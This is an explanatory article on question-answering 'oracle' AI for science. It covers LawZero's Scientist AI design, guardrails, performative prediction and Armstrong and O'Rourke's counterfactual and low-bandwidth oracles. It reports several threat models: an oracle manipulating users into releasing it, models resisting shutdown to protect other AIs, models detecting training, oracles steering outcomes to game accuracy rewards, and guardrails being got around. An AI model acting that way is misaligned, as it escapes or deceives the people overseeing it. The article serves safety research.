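# Question-Answering AI for Science: Specifying Open-Ended Goals and Verifying the Answers

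## What a question-answering AI for science is

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It doesn't order chemicals, run experiments or send messages. The person who asked the question reads the answer and decides what to do. Researchers usually contrast an oracle with an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes someone has set as its goals. A programming assistant that edits files, runs them and tries again until the tests pass is an agent, and so is a research system that takes a project from reading list to finished paper.

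Some researchers think oracles alone could provide a good part of what scientists hope to get from AI, at much lower risk. Whether they are right depends heavily on whether scientists can say exactly what they want from an oracle and recognise a good answer when they get one.

### One search for a drug, done twice

Take the search for a drug against pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs.

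A team gives an agent the objective (find a compound that stops the scarring), a budget, access to databases and perhaps an account with a contract laboratory. The agent searches the literature, chooses a protein to block, selects some compounds, orders tests, compares the results, drops that protein and tries another. Some weeks later, the team receives a candidate and a write-up. By then the agent has made hundreds of choices, and nobody on the team has looked at most of them.

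Existing systems already do much of this. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes two of them, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. Both propose hypotheses, design experiments to test them, interpret the data and change direction accordingly. For example, the company Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve condensates, which are droplets of protein and other molecules inside the cell. Co-Scientist suggested gluing them together instead, which might stop the cell from reading the DNA of MYC, a gene that drives many cancers. The researchers found the concept attractive, but it is not yet a drug.

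With an oracle, the chemist chooses each step herself. She asks which proteins, if a drug blocked them, would be most likely to slow the scarring, and gets a list with a probability beside each name. She picks the third because her laboratory already has a test for it. She then asks which approved drugs probably bind to that protein and what each would do to the liver. She orders two of them, runs the test, and puts the result into her next question. The oracle may have the same knowledge of chemistry as the agent, but the work is slower because it stops while she sleeps.

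Opinions differ on how much science loses by this. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a system doesn't need human-like agency to generate hypotheses or design good experiments to test them. If so, the chemist could also ask the system to design the experiment, and she would only have to decide whether to run it.

A few lines of code that send questions to an oracle and carry out its answers without anyone reading them first will turn the combined system into an agent. The definition covers only the system's output, not how it works inside. An oracle could be a mere tool, or it could be an agent with its own goals that can act only by giving answers, as Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 15*, summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's treatment of the subject. Yudkowsky held in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful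 oracle would need goals.

### From the question to its use

In any field, using a question-answering AI takes four steps: someone states a question, the system forms an answer, someone or something checks the answer, and someone acts on it.

The specification is the question as the system receives it. It is exactly what the asker requests, which may differ from what the asker wants. For example, a chemist who asks for the compound that most reduces scar tissue in mice may get a poison that stops all wounds from healing. This poison would meet the specification but be worthless as a medicine.

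When the system forms its answer, it can get the facts wrong, and attach a high probability to the mistake.

A verifier, which may be a person, a program or an experiment, checks the answer. It can accept a false answer or be too expensive to use. For example, a test on lung cells in a dish gives a result within days, but finding out whether patients breathe better takes a trial of months or years.

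The person who acts on a true answer can use it to do harm, or rely on it well beyond what the check covered.

An agent also goes through these steps many times, but it may do so with nobody watching, whereas an oracle's users can stop between any two steps.

### Why limit a system to answers

One reason for the limit is that an oracle affects the world only through its users. Bostrom (2005) made an early version of this argument in *Re: Passive AI*, a post to a mailing list on advanced AI. The goal of answering a question within simple constraints seemed to him easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. His sample instruction was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using certain circuits and certain sources of information, and to print it on ten pages. He wrote that one could then ask for advice on building more ambitious AI,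 or just for drugs to cure cancer.

A flawed specification is less immediately dangerous in an oracle than in an agent. Bengio and colleagues compare the goals people write for agents to laws, which nobody manages to draft without loopholes. An agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will tend to find the loopholes, and it may act on one before anyone notices. An oracle given a flawed specification at first produces only a bad piece of text, which someone would still have to read and follow.

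That protects readers only if they can tell that the text is bad. The other reason matters here: a good answer is often easier to check than to find. A computer may take months to split a large number into its prime factors, but only an instant to multiply them back together. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even an untrusted oracle could therefore be useful, so long as its users keep to questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to verify. Mathematical proofs are the standard case. Sarma and Hay note in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) that a program can usually verify a proof with much less computation than it takes to produce one.

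Medicine is a harder case. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Our chemist faces the same difficulty as researchers in biomedicine. There is dispute over how far the general claim holds for the questions scientists most want answered.

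The two reasons depend on each other more than their proponents sometimes admit. If users cannot check the oracle's answers, they will act on them without filtering out the bad ones, and limiting the oracle to acting through its users then offers little protection.

### Answers that do things

People have had roughly this worry since the idea was first discussed. Bostrom's 2005 message was a reply to Michael Wilson, another member of the list, who called an oracle "a tremendously dangerous thing to have around". Wilson argued that asking it for a plan of action lets it reshape the world through you as thoroughly as any agent could. Suppose the chemist receives a forty-step synthesis and can see that each step is sound chemistry, but can't see what the whole synthesis produces. She would do the lab work, but the AI would have made the important choices.

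In worse cases, the system deliberately manipulates its users. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) warned in *Thinking inside the box* that an advanced oracle could guess each person's weaknesses and find the arguments that would persuade them to give it power or set it free. Altruists would be no safer than anyone else, since the oracle could offer them an end to poverty or disease. But a system can also influence people without intending to. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that changes the result because voters read it.

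Bostrom conceded that whoever could put questions to an oracle would hold great power, and that someone would have to restrict the right to ask. But he argued that the wrong group could end up controlling the first very capable AI whatever form it takes, and that an unwise group without an oracle would presumably build something that acts on the world directly. This is a fair reply to people who have already decided to build one or the other, though it doesn't show that an oracle is safe.

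### Where the idea comes from

The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom. In 2005, when Wilson described the oracle as Bostrom's preferred option, Bostrom replied that this might be too strong and that he had no settled opinion. His 2012 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg was the first long treatment of the idea. It defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The paper found considerable difficulties even with this restriction, but cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unconfined systems.

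Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with two other kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts in the world independently, possibly in pursuit of long-term goals. In Grace's summary, the book treats all three as more or less able to do one another's work, so the choice among them is about control and makes little difference to what the AI can ultimately do. The book also notes that narrow oracles with superhuman skill, such as pocket calculators, have existed for a long time.

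Building on that point, Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay observed that the word "oracle" had come to mean two things. In the AI safety literature, it meant a general system, far more intelligent than people, that only answers questions. It could also mean a module that a larger system consults on one kind of problem, which they named a domain-specific oracle. The name also fits a system that people consult, if it answers questions only in a single field, such as algebra or protein structure. Sarma and Hay imagined oracles for physics and cell biology, and thought that primitive ones for mathematics already existed in computer algebra systems, programs such as *Mathematica* and Maple that solve equations and work out integrals in symbols.

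Computer algebra systems give wrong answers even though nobody suspects them of manipulating anyone. Sarma and Hay show one solving an equation that contains a fraction of two polynomials. The program simplifies the fraction before solving and returns x = 1 as a solution, although the original fraction is undefined there. In another example, the user asks for the integral of xⁿ and receives xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). This is correct for every value of n except −1, where the formula divides by zero and the true answer is the logarithm of x. The first error occurs because a computer algebra system is a large collection of separate algorithms behind one interface, and the algorithms that simplify and solve do not handle expressions in exactly the same way.

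A mathematician will probably catch either error, but in a long calculation it can carry through to everything that follows. Sarma and Hay also feared that a more general system might one day exploit such flaws to mislead its users. They proposed combining computer algebra with theorem provers, programs in which every step has to follow from stated axioms. In the terms used above, they wanted to give the oracle a better verifier.

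### Late 2026

Most AI systems that developers now build for research are agents. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a June survey, describes scientific AI as moving from conversational tools to software that pursues goals, but it still counts fully independent research agents as experimental. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents one of the newest agents. In its autonomous mode, the agent selects its own hypotheses and pursues them without input from a scientist.

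Scientists' day-to-day use is more mixed. The shift to agents is nearly complete at OpenAI, where the company's coding agent, Codex, produced 99.8 percent of the text that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Codex study points to work's agentic AI future with some surprises* (2026). Among individual customers the share was 16.5 percent, which probably still overstates how often they use an agent, because agents produce far more text per request than chats do. When Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March, 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing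 made up over half of the average scientist's use.

Much scientific question-answering is done by AI systems that are not oracles. A chatbot that explains a paper may run on the same model that operates someone's computer, and it only answers questions because nobody has yet asked it to do anything else.

Systems that only answer questions are now found mainly within single fields. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) inventories more than 2,600 specialised models, for tasks from weather forecasting to materials discovery. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Most of these models produce predictions, classifications or generated data within one domain, and the scientists surveyed in the study use them about as much as they use coding assistants. A general oracle for science is so far only a research proposal, developed most fully in Bengio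 and colleagues' design for Scientist AI.

The same survey of more than 600 scientists suggests that the first practical limit on any oracle would be testing and verifying its answers. Respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and reported spending a good deal of time verifying the output of AI systems.

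## How a system can answer questions without pursuing a goal

Yudkowsky held that a powerful oracle would need goals, but Scientist AI is an attempt to design one without them. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio and colleagues described the plan in 2025 without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied the mathematics, including a theorem about how likely the training is to produce something dangerous.

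The system would look simple to its users, who would enter a statement and get back the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. Most of the design concerns where that number comes from and what could distort it.

### What makes a system an agent

LawZero's researchers divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of a scale, which can only display weights. A language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. Intelligence is the ability to learn and to reason from what one has learned. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal.

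A chess engine is goal-directed because it scores winning above losing. A program that sorts lung scans into healthy and diseased is not goal-directed if its developers trained it only to match the data. It becomes slightly goal-directed once they count a missed disease as twice as bad as a false alarm. A hospital may well want missed diseases to count for more, but under this scheme it has to put that preference in the rule for acting on the probability of disease rather than in the program's training.

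In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a system needs intelligence, the ability to act, and a goal to pose the dangers they feared, so removing any one of the three would deal with most of the risk of losing control. Fornasiere and colleagues are more cautious and expect only a substantial reduction in that risk. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its central predictor can only return a probability, and the training is meant never to give it a goal.

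According to Bengio, current chatbots pick up goals in two ways. They learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, and then they learn to produce responses that people approve of. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that some models have gone against instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He suspects that this behaviour comes from human text, since people protect others like themselves and it's hard to see what reward a model would get for it.

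### Keeping claims apart from facts

To prevent the imitation, LawZero wants to first rewrite the training text, a process it calls contextualization. Each record becomes either a factual record or a communication act. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become a record that Ptolemy wrote it.

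Suppose a paper reports that a compound slows lung scarring in mice. The training data would include the fact that the paper reported this. The statement that the compound works is separate, and it is a latent variable, meaning that nobody has observed it directly, so the system has to estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues require the training to include this statement among the possible explanations of the report. Another explanation might be that the researchers got lucky with a small sample. If the compound works, that would also explain a successful replication elsewhere, so the statement becomes more probable as records of such replications accumulate.

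If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them. Fornasiere and colleagues expect a model trained on contextualized text to learn from those claims only about the people who make them. A user can then ask a question in the factual form and get an estimate of what is true, whereas an ordinary language model would give something a person might plausibly write.

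The division is less clear than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues give the Earth orbiting the Sun as an example of a verified fact, although nobody read it directly off an instrument, and they let designers treat some scientific statements as facts. Even a measurement usually gets into a dataset because somebody typed it into a table. Developers will have to decide a huge number of such cases, and Bengio and colleagues specify what the software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

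It is also unclear whether the factual form keeps its meaning in fields like history or psychology, where almost every record is a claim. Bengio and colleagues assume it does, because the same words appear in both forms and one underlying truth is often the shortest explanation of many reports. They want researchers to test this, for example by checking whether paraphrases and translations of a statement get the same probability.

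### Weighing the theories

What the system should ideally learn from these records is the posterior, the probabilities of competing theories after the data have been taken into account. Bengio and colleagues described it in words in 2025. In symbols:

P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

Here T is a theory, D is the data, and L(T) is the number of bits needed to write T down. The factor 2^(−L(T)) is the prior, the theory's weight before any data, which halves with every extra bit. P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory is true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the product for every theory and then scale the results to add up to 1.

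Suppose there are only two theories. On theory A, the compound slows scarring by blocking one protein. On theory B, it works only if a second protein is present. Theory B takes 3 more bits to write down, so before any data the odds favor A by 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1. The experimental results so far are 16 times as probable under B. The final odds of A to B are therefore 8 to 16, which gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3.

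The chemist now asks whether the compound will reduce scarring in her next group of mice. A gives this a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.3. The system averages the two, weighted by how probable each theory is:

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5

Neither theory predicts 0.5; the number reflects uncertainty about which theory is right. A system trained in the ordinary way can settle on one theory that fits the data, here perhaps B, and answer 0.3, ignoring A. This matters most when the question is about harm. If theory A predicts that the compound destroys the liver, a 1/3 chance that A is right is a good reason not to give the compound to anyone.

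The answer also depends on the language used to write the theories. In a language where A and B were equally long, A would end up with a probability of 1/17, and the answer would be about 0.34. More data would shrink the difference between languages, because the prior counts only once while evidence accumulates. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

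The sum takes a minute with two theories. Nobody could do it for every theory that can be written in English, mathematics or code, so developers would train a neural network, the predictor, to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when every answer matches the posterior. More computing power should bring the network closer to the posterior, but it won't make the posterior itself more accurate. If the data are misleading, even a perfect predictor will reproduce the resulting error.

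### Intermediate statements

A network that answers in one step is fast but can be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. The design therefore includes an explainer, a trained model that proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof sketch. For the chemist's question, one statement might be that the compound binds to its protein in living lungs.

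Suppose the predictor gives binding a probability of 0.8. It gives reduced scarring a probability of 0.5 if the compound binds and 0.05 if it doesn't. The combined answer is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.41. In practice, the system would try several sets of intermediate statements and average the results. The chemist could also read the statements and see that the answer depends almost entirely on whether the compound binds, which she can test.

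Fornasiere and colleagues allow the explainer to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, so long as the predictor judges them neutrally. This requirement seems a little too loose. A perfectly consistent predictor would reach the same probability whichever intermediate statements it considered, but a real one won't be perfectly consistent, so an explainer that always omits the liver could still shift the answer. The network might also contain knowledge that it can't express in words, which Bengio and colleagues concede the explainer would not reveal.

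### Withholding an answer

The predictor and explainer sit inside a scaffold, ordinary code that controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail. It gets two more estimates from the predictor, the probability of some specified harm if the user receives the answer and the probability if the user receives nothing. If the answer raises the risk too much, the scaffold withholds it.

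In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the probability at 55 percent. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

Bengio and colleagues compare the risks with and without an answer by their odds, on a logarithmic scale. If the risk without an answer were 1 percent, the toxin answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. An answer that raised the risk from one in a million to one in ten thousand would multiply them by 100. Any threshold that blocks the toxin answer would also block the second answer, although its danger is far smaller. A strict guardrail might withhold many answers about ordinary chemistry.

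The designers have to define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question. The guardrail also relies on silence being safe, which may not be true when a doctor needs an answer to treat an overdose. Answers that are harmless individually can also be harmful together, as when someone asks separately about each step of a forty-step synthesis. The guardrail can take earlier questions into account, but Bengio and colleagues have to assume that a long series of permitted answers stays within the limit.

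Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version accept only questions in the factual form, and none about what an agent would do. Otherwise, a user could ask how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD.

### Training that ignores consequences

The guardrail is only as good as the predictor's estimates, so the training must not push those estimates towards any particular outcome. LawZero's rule for this, called consequence-invariance, is that no part of the training may depend on the effects the predictor's answers have on the world.

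Under this rule, the predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its score depends only on how close its answers are to the posterior. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its outputs, usually breaks the rule. So does saving several versions of a network and keeping the one that did best after release. The predictor can still learn to predict the effects of its own answers, as the guardrail requires, though self-fulfilling answers need extra care. Events after release can enter a later version's training data as ordinary records.

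Bengio and colleagues also state the rule formally, in terms of symmetry. In one of their examples, a marker on a number line moves a step left or right at random, and predicting a step to the right makes that step more likely. Left and right are otherwise alike. A predictor that respects this symmetry must treat the two sides as mirror images, so its push on the marker at −3 must be the opposite of its push at +3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, but it could still steer it to 0, which is its own mirror image. The formal rule applies to the training process rather than to each intermediate predictor, because a partly trained network will make asymmetric errors anyway.

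The rule covers only a single training run. Over several generations, LawZero will presumably keep the designs that users find helpful and drop those that cause trouble, which would be a weak form of selection by consequences.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Even if training never rewards a goal, the network might acquire one by accident. It starts from random numbers and passes through many intermediate states, any of which could happen to be dangerous. The theorem limits the probability of this.

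"Dangerous" has an exact meaning here. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a tolerance. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the odds of that event by more than the tolerance, compared with never answering at all. Now sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

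probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short because the overall probability is an average over the bands. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times as common, the overall probability is at most one in a million.

The argument then depends on R and C being small, which the theorem doesn't establish. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. They imagine the predictor checking the replies of a chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users. The predictor would have to misjudge about 100 critical replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

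Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't require independence. But the number makes the case look much stronger than it is, because errors in neural networks often share a cause. A predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies, and the share of such predictors might be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would tend to clash with other statements the predictor has to get right.

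The argument for a small C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training rewards the harm, so dangerous predictors could become more common only through an accidental link with something it does reward, such as accuracy. This is plausible, but the theorem has to assume a limit on C. No one can directly compute R or C for a real network. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

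The wider safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough. For readers who doubt the limit on C, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that covers only the end of training. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior.

### What the argument leaves out

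LawZero described the result as "not an absolute guarantee" when it announced the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The argument covers one danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest errors caused by too little data or computing power, people who use honest answers to do harm, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

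For scientists, the theorem's most important limit is probably that it doesn't cover honest errors. The chemist is much more likely to get a wrong answer because few people have studied her protein than because the system is scheming against her. Averaging over theories should at least make the system less confident when the evidence is thin.

### Objections

By LawZero's definition, a predictor that estimates the chance of winning after each legal chess move has no preference for winning. Adding one line of code that plays the move with the highest estimate turns the predictor into a chess engine, so the difference between classifying moves and choosing them seems very small.

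LawZero replies that the goal belongs in that line of code, where anyone can read, change or delete it. People can't easily find a goal hidden in a network's weights. Training also never rewards the predictor for winning, so it doesn't push the predictor to misjudge positions. This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, but the combined system is still an agent.

The same trick works on any oracle, whatever its subject. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed defending against it with a guardrail run by another copy of the system. They added that technical measures wouldn't be enough without laws and treaties.

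Bengio told 80,000 Hours that after the guardrail, LawZero's next step is an agent built from the predictor, which would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Such an agent might find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. Bengio replies that the system can also estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This works only if the agent doesn't also find actions for which the system wrongly rates its answers as reliable.

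Another objection is that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what. Records of who took a drug and who recovered may not show whether the drug helped or whether healthier people were more likely to take it. Scientist AI would have records of experiments people have run, and when these leave the cause uncertain, the posterior should spread over the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to search databases and run simulations. But answering some questions will still require new experiments.

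The method may also be too expensive or arrive too late. Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the predictor from scratch on rewritten text. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep pace with the leading AI companies. At that point, the methods the researchers planned to use to approximate the posterior had worked only on short theories within single fields.

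Bengio says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the design can use the same raw data and most of the same tools as current models, and that it won't take a decade to build. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA has donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In the meantime, LawZero plans to build a guardrail by further training an existing model to predict what could go wrong with a request. The guardrail would be much quicker to build, but the theorem wouldn't cover it, because the existing model would already have learned to imitate people.

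### Tests so far

As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published any test of Scientist AI itself. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluations of the separate components are under way, and the formal paper leaves empirical validation to future work.

In late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed only one experiment, which used existing language models. The researchers switched off part of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, at one sentence of a text. They asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have long used this kind of switching off, known as dropout, during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to detect that it is being trained. If so, developers would have another reason to distrust how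 current models behave in training. The experiment didn't test LawZero's alternative to these models.

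## Questions whose answers change the outcome

Suppose a research council asks an oracle how likely a ten-year programme on lung scarring is to produce a drug, and publishes the answer. If the oracle says 5 percent, the council cuts the budget, the best researchers leave, and the chance becomes 5 percent. If it says 60 percent, the programme attracts enough money and postdocs to make that figure correct. Either forecast would be accurate, so asking for an accurate forecast doesn't determine which one the council gets.

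A prediction can change the outcome it predicts because people act on it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. Some of these predictions make themselves wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it is no longer the fastest.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces economists' debate about this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a self-consistent forecast, one that is still right after everyone has read it, exists whenever people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. The council's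 problem is that it has two self-consistent forecasts.

### What a reward for accuracy favours

Developers who want honest forecasts usually train with a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. A common one penalises the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance of success is q, the expected penalty is

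q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second how wrong the forecast is. Normally a forecaster can affect only the second term, which is zero when p = q. But if the forecast changes q, the forecaster can also lower the first term by making the outcome more certain.

The second term is zero for both of the council's possible forecasts. The first term is 0.0475 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.24 for the 60 percent forecast. An oracle that picks its answer by expected score will therefore announce 5 percent and end the programme, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a likely success. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes an oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless within a week. If investors trust the oracle enough, the company goes bankrupt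 and the oracle receives the full reward.

The oracle's best-scoring forecast may be false. Suppose the programme's chance of success is 15 percentage points plus half the published forecast. Only a forecast of 30 percent would then match the actual chance, and its expected penalty is 0.21. A forecast of zero would be false, since the programme would still have a 15 percent chance of success, but its expected penalty is only 0.15.

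Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to averaged 0.10.

A better scoring rule helps only a little. With two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, some rule will keep the error as small as the designer likes. But that rule has to penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

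All this assumes a system that considers its own influence when it answers. Ordinary training on old records doesn't reward that, because past outcomes can't respond to new forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways it could happen anyway. A system might search for the answer with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever version made the best forecasts after release, which LawZero's training rule forbids. Or a system trained only on old records might keep pursuing accuracy once it can influence events.

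### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) removes the incentive by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Its worst-case assumptions are that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the highest possible reward by escaping, and that some message would persuade people to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle first writes its answer. A random process then hides the answer with some small probability, an event they call an erasure. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down, and only then read the answer. If there is an erasure, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value is known and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

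Let F be the quantity the question is about, such as a share price in three months, and let o be the oracle's answer. With the squared penalty as the scoring rule, the reward is

R = −(F − o)² if the answer is hidden, and R = 0 if people read it

The answers people read contribute nothing, whatever they say. The expected reward is therefore

−P(hidden) × [variance of F if hidden + (mean of F if hidden − o)²]

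Since nobody reads a hidden answer, the answer o can't affect the mean or variance of F. The oracle can improve only the squared term, which is zero when o equals the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of hiding the answer scales the whole reward but doesn't change which answer is best, so hiding can be rare. A message can manipulate the operators only if they read it, and by then the reward is already fixed at zero.

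The argument holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scorer. The oracle also learns slowly when erasures are rare, because it gets feedback only when an answer is erased.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. When nobody saw the forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0 in steps of 1. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and each company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been otherwise plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero when the forecast was hidden, but not when it was public.

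Take the company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The trained oracle answers 6, and once the operators publish this, the company earns

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The self-consistent forecast x satisfies x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, so 0.4x = 4.2 and x = 10.5. The oracle's answer of 6 is correct if there is no forecast, but when people read that answer, the outcome becomes 7.8, so the answer is 1.8 too low.

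### Why a laboratory would have to test blind

A share price becomes known whether or not anyone consults an oracle, but the answer to a scientific question often stays unknown until someone runs the experiment. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer this well only if, whenever its answer is hidden, someone tests the treatment and gives the result to the scorer.

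Suppose the chemist asks about 500 compounds and the system hides one answer in a hundred. She then has to test about five compounds without seeing their forecasts, even if she thinks some aren't worth testing. If she skips those, the oracle gets no useful feedback about unpromising compounds, and she can't rely on its answers about the rest of them. If she tests the five in mice, the answers she sees for the other compounds are predictions about mice. To get predictions about patients, she would need to run a clinical trial for every hidden answer.

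She also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. If she would, the first oracle's best answer predicts what happens after she reads the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the erasures are imaginary. The oracle predicts what would happen if its users saw a blank screen, but the users actually read every answer, so none are lost. However, the system has no records of people looking at blank screens to learn from. It might have to learn from occasions when users received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

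The same paper points out that people sometimes want a self-defeating prophecy. If the council asks what could go wrong with its programme, it wants to hear about the problems that would arise if nobody warned it, so that it can prevent them. A prediction about a world where nobody reads the answer is exactly what it needs.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The operators list the permitted answers, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no", and leave out any that might help the oracle escape. Each reward depends only on what happens before the next question, so that the oracle gains nothing by spreading a plan over several harmless-looking answers.

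Using several oracles can undo this protection. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Together the halves make a 10-bit message, which might be dangerous even though each half is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

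A short list makes manipulation harder, but an answer can still come true because the oracle gave it. The design therefore suits questions where the best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it, even if hearing it would shift the probabilities somewhat.

It can also handle some questions for which success is hard to define in advance. Suppose the council wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. If it funds only the oracle's choice and the project does fairly well, the council can't tell whether the choice was good, because it has no other project to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the council also fund a project drawn at random from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The council can judge "better" however it likes, even subjectively.

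The random project is a sensible baseline, since a good decade for the whole field would help both projects. But scientists may join a project because the oracle chose it. To rule that out, the council would have to give the two projects equal money and keep secret which one the oracle chose, possibly for years. A single comparison is also noisy, because the random project might happen to be the best on the list. And the oracle can only rank ideas that people have already written down.

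### Two predictors in competition

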